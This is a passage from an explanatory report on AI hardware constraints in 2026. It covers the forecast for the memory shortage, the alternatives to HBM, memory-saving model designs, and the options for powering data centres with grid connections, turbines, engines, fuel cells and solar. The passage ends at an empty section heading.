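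TrendForce disagrees about 2028. In late November 2026 it forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in early 2028, or a quarter sooner if things went badly. Its reasons include limited electricity for data centres, an expected turn in American policy against building them, and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less support to smaller cloud companies. Chinese cloud companies had already cut their orders, though American ones bought most of the supply they gave up. Thomas points out in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028* that prices can drop while demand is still growing, if supply grows faster.

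Digitec's *Trendforce* partly reconciles these forecasts. TrendForce forecasts the price of ordinary DRAM, whereas the makers are discussing all memory, including HBM, and a market can stay short while price increases shrink. But falling prices in 2028 are hard to reconcile with Mehrotra's prediction. The makers also have a stronger negotiating position when customers believe the shortage will be long.

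The record of recent forecasts favours the makers so far. In February 2026 IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow by 2 percent that year, according to The Straits Times' *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*. By December it was forecasting a 12.6 percent drop. But forecasters often underestimate a shortage while it is getting worse, and that doesn't show that this one will last until 2030. Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, reports that Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029.

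Chinese factories could add to a glut. Musk predicted in October 2026 that Chinese makers would produce memory in large volumes from 2028, and shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 10 percent in a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doubts that supply will exceed demand even in 2029. Investors quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Musk warned of a chip glut from China in 2028* expect China to take time to catch up, particularly in HBM. Chinese makers could still affect HBM indirectly by pushing down the price of ordinary DRAM, which would give the Korean and American makers more reason to put their wafers into HBM.

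Long-term contracts are the main reason to expect a milder cycle than before, but buyers may try to escape them if prices collapse. Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory, and its customers have backed their agreements with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, which is about a fifth of the value. Many of the contracts include minimum prices, but these protect Micron only if customers honour them. If the market price fell by half, a customer who broke its contract and lost only the deposit would still save money, so Micron would probably have to renegotiate or go to court.

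A fall in memory prices needn't stop construction as it did in 2023. SK Hynix has an operating margin of 80 percent, so its prices could drop by three-quarters and it would still cover its present costs, if it sold as much as before. The new factories will raise those costs, leaving less room for prices to fall by 2028. Even then, prices could fall a long way before memory makers had the same reason to stop building.

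## Replacing high-bandwidth memory with other memory, other chips or leaner models

AI companies that can't get enough HBM can try to use less of it. Chip designers have considered replacing it with ordinary DRAM, graphics memory or SRAM, and flash makers are developing a new kind of memory for the same purpose. By December 2026 none of these had replaced HBM in its main use. Developers have had more success with models that use less memory, but longer texts and more users have taken up much of the memory saved.

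### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt at once. Memory bandwidth limits decode, the stage in which it writes the answer one token at a time. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research report, finds that Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

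The weights are only part of what the chip has to read. For every token in the text so far, the model computes a key, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is to the next one, and a value, which it mixes into the result in proportion to that relevance. Computing all of these again at every step would be wasteful, so the chip stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes for one user is

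2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

The factor of 2 is needed because the model stores both keys and values. A head is one of several sets of comparisons that each layer makes in parallel. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 80 layers, with 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, its cache grows by about 330 kilobytes with every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000.

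Batching lets a GPU load the weights once for many users, but each user still needs a separate cache. This model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which leaves 148 of a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes for caches. That is enough for about 110 users with 4,000-token texts, or three with 128,000-token texts. A substitute for HBM therefore needs enough capacity as well as enough bandwidth.

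Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. If the weights and caches fill the memory and the model uses all of them for each token, this is also the shortest possible time per token. The table's figures for Rubin and the Groq 3 LPU, an SRAM chip that Nvidia sells, come from Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026). Those for the Rubin CPX, an Nvidia chip with graphics memory, come from Patel, Nishball and Chen's *Another Giant Leap* (2025), and those for flash come from StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* (2026).

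| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 on one Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
| GDDR7 on one Rubin CPX | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | 64 ms |
| SRAM on one Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| High-bandwidth flash, one planned stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 320 ms |

### Ordinary DRAM on the same edge

DDR5 looks like an attractive substitute because a wafer of it holds three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The difficulty is connecting it. Wires to memory leave a logic die along its edges, and Patel compares what fits into the 11 to 13 millimetres of edge that one HBM4 stack occupies. The stack has 2,048 data connections, each of which carries about 10 billion bits per second:

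2,048 × 10 billion / 8 = 2.56 terabytes per second.

In the same space as high-bandwidth memory, DDR5 has 64 or 128 connections, each carrying about 8 billion bits per second. This gives 64 or 128 gigabytes per second, a fortieth or a twentieth of what high-bandwidth memory provides.

Replacing Rubin's eight HBM stacks with DDR5 would cut the chip's total bandwidth from about 20 terabytes per second to between 0.5 and 1. Reading the 140 gigabytes of Llama 2's weights would take 140 to 270 milliseconds instead of 7. A single user would get four to seven tokens per second instead of almost 150, and the arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time.

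DDR5 might not even save wafers. Patel argues for comparing memory by bandwidth per wafer, and a rough calculation favors HBM on that measure. Each of Rubin's HBM4 stacks holds 36 gigabytes and supplies about 71 gigabytes per second for every gigabyte of capacity. A common PC memory module with 16 gigabytes and 64 connections supplies 4. HBM therefore has about 18 times as much bandwidth per bit. A wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of DDR5, but HBM still has four to six times as much bandwidth per wafer. An operator who needs a certain total bandwidth would therefore use more DRAM wafers with DDR5 than with HBM.

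Patel's interviewer suggested that some customers might accept the loss of speed. When an AI agent works alone for hours, nobody is waiting for each word, so a slow, cheap version of a model could run on DDR5. Patel replied that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five on existing HBM hardware by running it at about half the speed. He said Anthropic doesn't do this because nobody wants a slow model. A job that takes hours would take a day, and the most valuable jobs tend to be urgent.

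The analyst offers no sales figures to support this judgement of what buyers want. If he is right, DDR5 will be hard to sell, because a service using it would have to be cheaper than a slow service on HBM and would be several times slower still. DDR5 would be more attractive if HBM became so expensive that customers whose agents can tolerate delays could not afford any other service.

Li and colleagues propose getting around the edge limit by connecting many modules of LPDDR6, a low-power type of DRAM, to a new bridge chip that several GPUs share. Fast serial links between the bridge and each GPU provide about as much bandwidth as HBM. Each GPU keeps a small, fast local memory, and the system copies weights into it shortly before the GPU needs them. In simulations, four GPUs with this design performed at least as well as eight Nvidia H200s, and the local memory could be up to 93 percent smaller.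 Fetching weights early is plausible because decode goes through them in a fixed order, but someone would first have to develop the bridge chip.

### A graphics-memory chip for prefill

HBM is easier to replace in a chip that only has to do prefill. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7, the DRAM in gaming graphics cards. Patel, Nishball and Chen explain that running prefill on a normal Rubin GPU wastes most of the bandwidth that makes HBM so much more expensive than other DRAM. The CPX can do 20 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 60 percent as many as the Rubin GPU, but has only a tenth of the GPU's memory bandwidth.

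These figures put the CPX's ridge point at 10,000 operations per byte, compared with about 1,600 for the Rubin GPU. At 4-bit precision a byte holds two weights, and each weight needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, so prefill does four operations per byte for each token in the prompt. A prompt of 2,500 tokens would in principle keep all of the chip's arithmetic units busy. The chip would reach 0.04 percent of its peak speed in decode with a single user.

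The CPX would have eased shortages of both memory and CoWoS packaging. It used GDDR7, which cost less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Because it had a single logic die and no HBM, it did not need CoWoS. Five CPX chips match three Rubin GPUs in peak arithmetic speed, with 640 gigabytes of GDDR7 instead of 864 gigabytes of HBM. If a wafer yields three times as many bits of GDDR7 as of HBM, using CPX chips in place of Rubin GPUs for prefill would cut the DRAM wafers needed by about three-quarters.

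Nvidia planned to sell racks with 144 CPX chips alongside 72 Rubin GPUs. The CPX chips would process the prompts and send the KV caches to the Rubin GPUs, which would generate the answers. Each rack would draw about 370 kilowatts, compared with 190 for a rack without CPX chips. Lockwood lists the coding tool Cursor and the video company Runway among the launch partners and gives the end of 2026 as the planned release date.

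Six months after the announcement, neither the keynote nor the slides at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026 mentioned the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Lockwood calls the chip cancelled. Tom's Hardware infers from the slides that Nvidia removed it from the roadmap, but says that Nvidia has not officially confirmed this and that customers who have already adapted their software might still receive some of the chips.

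The published reasons are also guesses by outsiders. Tom's Hardware suggests that Nvidia turned to the Groq 3 LPU because it needs little external memory, while GDDR7 production was still growing. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know* argues that the CPX offered little that the Rubin GPU didn't. The first explanation is incomplete, because the Groq chip speeds up decode and the CPX was for prefill. Memory prices may also have mattered. GDDR7 is a type of DRAM, so the jump in DRAM prices would have reduced the saving that justified the CPX.

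### SRAM moves the shortage to logic wafers

In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running language models, and to hire its engineers. The first chip from the deal is the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). It keeps its data in SRAM on the logic die, where the arithmetic units can access it at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU.

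An LPU holds only 500 megabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for a Rubin GPU. A model with 500 billion parameters at 8-bit precision takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on two Rubin GPUs with 76 gigabytes left for KV caches. The same model needs 1,000 LPUs, before counting any caches. Nvidia sells LPUs in racks of 256, called LPX, so the model would fill nearly four racks.

SRAM also needs more silicon per bit than DRAM, and the silicon has to be a more expensive kind. At the density of TSMC's 2-nanometre SRAM, 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 500 gigabytes would cover about 105,000 square millimetres, or one and a half wafers. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 dies, it would cover about a third of a DRAM wafer. The real difference is larger, because an LPU also has arithmetic circuits and its maker uses an older process. Newer processes won't help much, since SRAM cells have almost stopped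 shrinking.

Replacing HBM with SRAM would therefore turn a shortage of memory wafers into a much bigger demand for logic wafers. Nvidia reduces the problem by having its LPUs made outside TSMC, where capacity is tight. The Tribune's *Nvidias Groq 3 LPX chip pushes Samsung foundry closer to profitability* (2026) reports that Samsung is the only manufacturer, on a 4-nanometre line, and that its contract chipmaking business was losing money for lack of such orders. So the LPU uses logic capacity that AI companies had largely left alone.

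That capacity is still small for this purpose. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung raised production from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000. If all 15,000 wafers held nothing but SRAM at TSMC's best density, they would store about 5 million gigabytes. That is as much as the HBM on 17,500 Rubin GPUs, fewer than half the 40,000 in Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt data centre.

Nvidia doesn't present the LPU as a replacement for HBM. Its developer site describes an arrangement in which the Rubin GPUs keep the KV cache in HBM and compute the attention, while the LPUs compute the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the model's weights. The GPUs and LPUs exchange results for every token. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes another arrangement, in which the Rubin GPUs handle prefill and transfer the cache to the LPUs once, and the LPUs do all of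 the decode with the weights in SRAM. Both arrangements require Rubin GPUs, and each LPX rack also contains 12 terabytes of DDR5.

The LPU's main benefit to customers is speed. Nvidia says it produced a median of 3,431 tokens per second from Google's Gemma 4 31B, with a text of 100,000 tokens, in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At 8-bit precision, that model's weights would take up a quarter of one rack's SRAM, so the result is weaker evidence about models several times larger than a rack's SRAM. Nvidia also advertises a projected increase of up to 35 times in output per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters.

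Nvidia (2026) announced on August 24 that the LPX was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be its first user. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*, reports that Nebius expected to have its racks running later in the year. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*, reports that neither company has disclosed the size of the order or the delivery schedule. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March that a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding would use Groq chips. If that happens, it would support Patel's claim that buyers pay for speed but do little to reduce the need for HBM.

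### Flash beside the processor

Unlike SRAM, high-bandwidth flash (HBF) has the advantage of capacity. It places an HBM-style stack of flash dies next to the processor. The first technical specification, which Sandisk (2026) and SK Hynix published in August, allows up to 512 gigabytes per stack. TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* (2026) compares this with 48 to 64 gigabytes for an HBM4 stack. The specification allows read speeds from 0.4 to 3 terabytes per second, and the fastest would match a typical HBM4 stack.

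Flash takes much longer than DRAM to begin a read, but a system can hide the delay when reads are predictable, as they are for weights. Wear is a bigger problem, because each write damages the cells. It matters little for model weights, which seldom change, but the KV cache grows with every token. If one 512-gigabyte stack stored the caches for 10,000 new Llama 2 tokens per second, it would take in 3.3 gigabytes per second and fill up every two and a half minutes. Cells that survive 35,000 rounds of writing, like those in Samsung's first vertical flash, would last about two months. HBF stores one bit per cell, which can extend the life of flash about tenfold, but the stack would still wear out in under two years. HBF is better suited to weights and to caches that many requests reuse, such as the cache for a long document.

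Sandisk calculates that one GPU with high-bandwidth flash (HBF) could hold a model that needs eight GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that four GPUs with HBF could produce as many tokens as those eight. StorageReview points out that these are vendor figures for a chip that doesn't exist yet, and that Sandisk's chart has no numbers on its speed axis.

Sandisk's schedule has already slipped. In August 2025 the company aimed to deliver the first memory samples in the second half of 2026. A year later it had finished designing the first die and promised samples in 2027, and TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) cites bank analysts who expect mass production in 2028. In December 2026 Sandisk's chief executive still aimed to get devices to customers in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Sandisk Sees Robust AI Demand as Hyperscaler Deals Support 80% Gross Margins*.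 The company first has to show that the dies work, stack them without too many failures, and test them for heat and wear.

Sandisk also needs a factory to make HBF. ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* explains that the company gets its flash wafers from a joint venture with Kioxia, which has not joined the HBF group and is developing a different kind of fast flash. Google has joined the group, but as of August 2026 Nvidia had announced no plans to use HBF.

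If HBF works, it would move demand to flash wafers, which would supply far more memory per unit of area. HeadTopics' *Bernstein* reports the research firm Bernstein's estimate that HBF needs about 6.5 times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary three-bit flash. At that ratio, HBF based on Micron's 232-layer flash from 2022 would store 2.2 gigabits per square millimetre, about 14 times the density of SK Hynix's HBM3. TrendForce expects designers to use HBM for the data a chip needs fastest and HBF for the rest.

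### Arithmetic inside the memory

Processing in memory avoids the bandwidth limit by doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory chips, so the weights travel a very short distance and only the results go to the main processor. This could also save energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites figures for an older manufacturing process, where fetching 64 bits from separate DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation takes only a few.

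The same review describes this as the most promising near-term response to the memory limit, as an addition to GPUs. Samsung presented a version of HBM with arithmetic units in 2021, and SK Hynix followed with a version of graphics memory in 2022, yet the Rubin GPU still does its arithmetic on logic dies. Arithmetic circuits take space from memory cells, which is a drawback when memory capacity is scarce. Samsung's stack held 6 gigabytes, whereas an ordinary eight-die stack of that generation held 8.

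### Models that read less

Model developers have reduced memory use further than hardware designers have, and their changes work on existing chips. Grouped-query attention, for example, shrinks the KV cache by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values, instead of giving each head its own as in the original design. The review gives figures for two Meta models of similar size at 128,000 tokens. The cache of Llama 2 7B, which uses the original design, would take up 68.7 gigabytes, while that of Llama 3 8B, which groups its heads, takes up 17.2. Grouping preserves most of the original's quality, but sharing a single set among all heads loses more.

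The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with latent attention. The model compresses the keys and values for each token into one shorter list of numbers, stores only that list, and uses it to compute attention. The cache is about a tenth the size it was in the original design, with similar or better quality. The method needs extra arithmetic, which adds little time on a chip whose decode speed is limited by memory, but more on one with slow arithmetic, such as the H20-3e.

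Sparse attention reads only part of the cache for each new token. This saves bandwidth but not capacity, because the whole cache has to stay in memory in case later tokens draw on other parts of it. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, uses a small index to select 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is less than 2 percent of the main cache, although the chip has to scan the index too. DeepSeek reported that, compared with the version it was based on, the model's score fell from 80.7 to 79.9 percent on graduate-level science questions and rose from 88.4 to 89.3 percent on a mathematics contest. DeepSeek also cut its prices by more than half.

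Mixture-of-experts models apply a similar idea to the weights. They divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95 percent of its parameters inactive at a time. All the experts still have to be in memory, so these models need a lot of capacity for the amount of arithmetic they do. Li and colleagues find that the number of operations per token, relative to the memory a model occupies, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. By contrast, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips per gigabyte of memory rose 34-fold from the older V100 to the GB200.

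Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 2's weights shrink from 140 gigabytes to 35, and decode can run up to four times faster because the chip reads a quarter as much data. According to the review, methods that adjust the remaining weights to offset rounding errors can use three or four bits per weight with minimal loss of accuracy.

The numbers a model computes as it runs, called activations, are harder to compress. In models above about 6.7 billion parameters, a few activations are around 100 times larger than the rest. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, and if these are spread evenly from −100 to 100, only about three fall between −1 and 1, where most activations are. Engineers either store the few large activations at higher precision or rescale the weights to make the activations more even. Quantisation can't go much further, though. Going from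 16 bits to 4 cut the memory needed per number by a factor of four, while going from 4 to 2 would only halve it and would add far more rounding error.

### Where the savings go

In an ordinary market, leaner models could reduce demand for memory. Memory makes up about a third of spending on AI data centres, so halving the memory per token would lower the total cost by about a sixth. If token prices fell by the same proportion, usage would have to double for operators to want as much memory as before, which would be a very strong response to a small price cut.

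Developers can, however, use the saved memory to handle longer texts. Li and colleagues note that the early model Grok-1 could handle 8,000 tokens, while Qwen3 can handle 128,000 and DeepSeek's models 160,000. With a twentyfold increase in length from Grok-1 to DeepSeek's models and a tenfold saving from latent attention, the largest possible cache doubles. Most requests are much shorter than the maximum, but agents that read many documents and keep long records of their work are making long texts more common. Serving more users at once also makes better use of a GPU's arithmetic units, so operators deliberately fill most of its memory with caches and can add users when each cache shrinks.

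During a shortage, memory makers sell everything they produce, so the savings can't reduce total memory use. Operators get more tokens from the same memory, and the effect on demand shows up in prices. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that token prices fell by nearly 60 percent between May and November 2026. Nvidia says that over the same months usage rose, and customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Demand for computing therefore grew faster than efficiency. Cheaper tokens probably account for part of that growth, though better models attracted customers too.

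Nvidia's purchasing also gives no sign that the company expects to need less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, when the LPU was already in full production. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

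## Electric power: turbines, engines and generation at the data centre

AI companies have found it easier to replace scarce power equipment than to replace HBM. A chip runs equally well on electricity from the grid, a gas turbine or a ship's engine, so a developer who can't get one can try another. The substitutes usually cost more and burn more fuel, but electricity is a small enough part of the cost of AI computing that developers can afford them. Developers have ordered far more of this equipment than they have put into operation.

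### Why a grid connection takes years

A power grid has to match supply and demand almost exactly every second. Before a utility connects a large new customer, its engineers study whether the extra load could destabilise the network. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how a rush of applications overwhelmed this process. Developers apply to several utilities at once, and each speculative application lengthens the queue, which gives other developers a reason to apply widely too. In mid-2024 one Ohio utility had requests for 35 gigawatts, and 68 percent of them came from applicants who didn't yet control any land.

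Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study for the data firm Cleanview, reports that large customers were requesting about 226 gigawatts from the Texas grid in November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Connecting a data centre to the grid in northern Virginia can take seven years.

The queues overstate demand, since many of the projects in them will never be built, but real demand is also growing faster than the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect American data centres to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026. New power plants add only about 15 gigawatts a year that grid operators count as dependable, and other customers need some of that. On these figures, the grid's spare capacity runs out by 2027. Utilities also deliver late. One that has promised 500 megawatts for 2027 may later change the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers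 and high-voltage circuit breakers any sooner.

### Why large turbines are sold out

A developer who wants to avoid the grid would ideally build a combined-cycle plant. A gas turbine burns the fuel, and its hot exhaust boils water to drive a steam turbine. The best of these plants turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for the large turbines.

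GE Vernova's orders and reservations reached 122 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). GE Vernova (2025) had reported 62 gigawatts a year earlier. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) gives the company's planned output as 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At that pace, GE Vernova would not clear its backlog until about mid-2031, even if it took no more orders. Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi at 69 and 35 gigawatts.

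Some of this demand may disappear. In July 2026, 63 of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts under contract were reservations that customers hadn't yet turned into firm orders, according to its *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026). Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, find that some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. These buyers can sell their places in the queue. In one sale, the new owner paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

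Turbine makers have been slow to expand for much the same reason as memory makers. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, just before the dot-com crash and the collapse of the energy trader Enron ended the boom. Its annual output fell below 10 gigawatts at its lowest point between 2017 and 2022. Its target of 24 gigawatts would only restore the level of 2007 to 2016. Pandey and colleagues report that GE is adding staff and machinery without enlarging its factories.

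Turbine blades are another constraint. They have to withstand extreme heat and stress, so manufacturers make them from single crystals of nickel alloy. Four firms produce most of the West's supply, and they also sell to jet engine makers. Some blades take 60 to 90 weeks to manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*.

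### Smaller turbines, jet engines, piston engines and fuel cells

The table compares the main ways to generate power from gas. Costs cover the installed plant. Pandey and colleagues estimated most of the costs and waiting times in December 2025, when both were rising.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Typical wait | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle with large turbines | Hundreds of MW | $1,500–2,000 | About 6 years in the US, then 2 to build | 122 GW on order or reserved at GE Vernova, for all customers |
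| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Part of the 1.5 GW that xAI operates |
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | Nearly 1 GW ordered from GE Vernova by the developer Crusoe |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | 45 GW in development for US data centres |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install after delivery | 3.8 GW ordered from Bloom Energy |

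In 2024, xAI had its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, running in about four months using rented turbines and engines small enough to be mounted on trucks. Renting let it avoid the manufacturers' queues, but the supply of machines for rent is limited.

The jet-derived turbines, called aeroderivatives, are aircraft engines adapted to turn a generator. The company ProEnergy makes some of them by rebuilding used engine cores from Boeing 747s. Crusoe, which builds data centres for OpenAI, also ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power plant. The order is for 1.2 gigawatts and costs $1.25 billion, or about $1,000 per kilowatt, before shipping and installation. Boom plans to deliver only 200 megawatts in 2027.

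Piston engines have become the most popular substitute. They work like car engines but can be 14 metres long. They run much cooler than turbines, so they need little of the alloy that limits turbine production, and their makers have been quicker to expand. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engine, plans to expand from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, finds that the engine capacity planned for American data centres more than tripled in the first half of 2026.

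The drawback is the number of machines to maintain. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have more than five hundred engines. If each needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, technicians will carry out over 2,000 services a year.

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that causes smog, so permits are easier to get. They cost about twice as much as engines, and the stacks inside them last only five or six years. Bloom expected to be able to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026.

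### Anthropic takes over another company's order

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for up to 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators. The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. OnePWR had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier and needed more money to complete the purchase. The National Law Review reports that the generators are piston engines and expects delivery within two years.

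The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt, including engineering and construction. That is at the top of the normal range for engines, so Anthropic seems to have paid little extra for OnePWR's place in the queue. Anthropic will have power sooner, but the deal didn't add to the world's supply of generators, so Caterpillar's next customer will wait as long as before.

An on-site plant needs more generating capacity than its servers use, because it also has to power the cooling and include spare machines. The Shackelford County campus, for example, will have 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of servers. At that ratio, Anthropic's purchase of 1.7 gigawatts of generators could support about 1 gigawatt of servers.

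### Why buyers can afford expensive power

Patel estimates that an Nvidia H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building and the electricity. If the price of power doubled, the chip would cost about $1.50. The extra ten cents is equal to the original power bill, so

cost per hour = $1.30 + $0.10 × (new power price / old power price).

Electricity accounts for about ten cents of the $1.40 hourly cost of an H100, or about 7 percent. This is plausible, because if an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, ten cents an hour means about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable price for a large industrial customer. Some AI companies have rented H100s for $2.40 an hour. At that rate, doubling the power price would cut the owner's margin from $1.00 to $0.90 an hour.

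Expensive generators also add little to the hourly cost of a chip. Patel thinks buyers could pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant. For a chip that uses 1.4 kilowatts, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $2,800, or about six cents an hour over five years, before interest and spare capacity.

Delaying a data centre usually costs more than building a power plant for it. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a plant for 1 gigawatt of servers at about $5 billion, while Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. If the chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse, a plant that gets them running five or six months sooner brings in enough revenue to cover its cost. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

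The case for the plant is weaker if the developer could install the chips elsewhere or buy them later, because the developer then loses only the profit during a delay. At a rent of $2.00 an hour and a cost of $1.40, profit is 30 percent of revenue, and the plant has to shorten the delay by about a year and a half to pay for itself. That is still much less than the wait for a grid connection in northern Virginia.

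The calculation depends on chips staying expensive. Patel suggests that energy could rise to 30 percent of a cluster's cost if chipmakers' profit margins fell, and doubling the power price would then raise the total cost by 30 percent. Fuel prices are also a risk, and TechRadar's *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators* cites analysts who expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030.

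### Matching the grid's reliability

The American grid delivers power about 99.93 percent of the time, with roughly six hours of outages a year. An on-site plant has to match this with far fewer machines. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200-megawatt data centre with 26 engines of 11 megawatts each. Normally 23 of them run at about 80 percent load. If one fails, the others increase their output, and the three spares remain available. An operator with a single large turbine would need a second one as backup, so small engines require less spare capacity, which offsets some of the cost of the extra fuel they burn.

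AI training also makes unusual demands on a power plant, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb the swings. Battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across the data-centre customers of Liberty Energy, an American power supplier.

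### Solar power and spare grid capacity

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, pipeline or air permit, but few developers have tried to run a data centre on them. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials operate a small one in Nevada with 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

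Scaling this up to supply a steady gigawatt would take at least 4 gigawatts of panels, if they produce a quarter of their rated output on average. Maintaining that supply through 14 hours of darkness would take 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries, more than 200 times as much as in Nevada. At an assumed $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost about $7,600 per kilowatt of steady supply, more than twice Patel's limit. It would still need backup for cloudy weeks, and the savings on fuel would come slowly.

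When solar panels, batteries and fuel cells run without the grid, they also supply too little current in a short circuit to trip conventional circuit breakers reliably. These breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current in a short circuit, but the electronics in solar, battery and fuel cell systems limit them to between 1.2 and 2 times. An all-solar site therefore needs extra spinning machines to supply that surge.

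Developers could also make better use of the existing grid. Utilities size it for the hottest hours of the year, so part of it is idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that batteries or rarely used gas plants could cover those peaks and free about 20 percent of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts. The gas plants would cost about $1,375 per kilowatt, based on the average Martos uses, but they too would need turbines.

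Patel concedes that the regulation is difficult, and the approved arrangements are much smaller than his estimate. By May 2026 Texas regulators had allowed two data centres to draw on existing power plants if each plant could return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. One of the data centres needs 760 megawatts. In Michigan, regulators approved nearly 1.4 gigawatts of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global.

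### Permits, pipelines and neighbours

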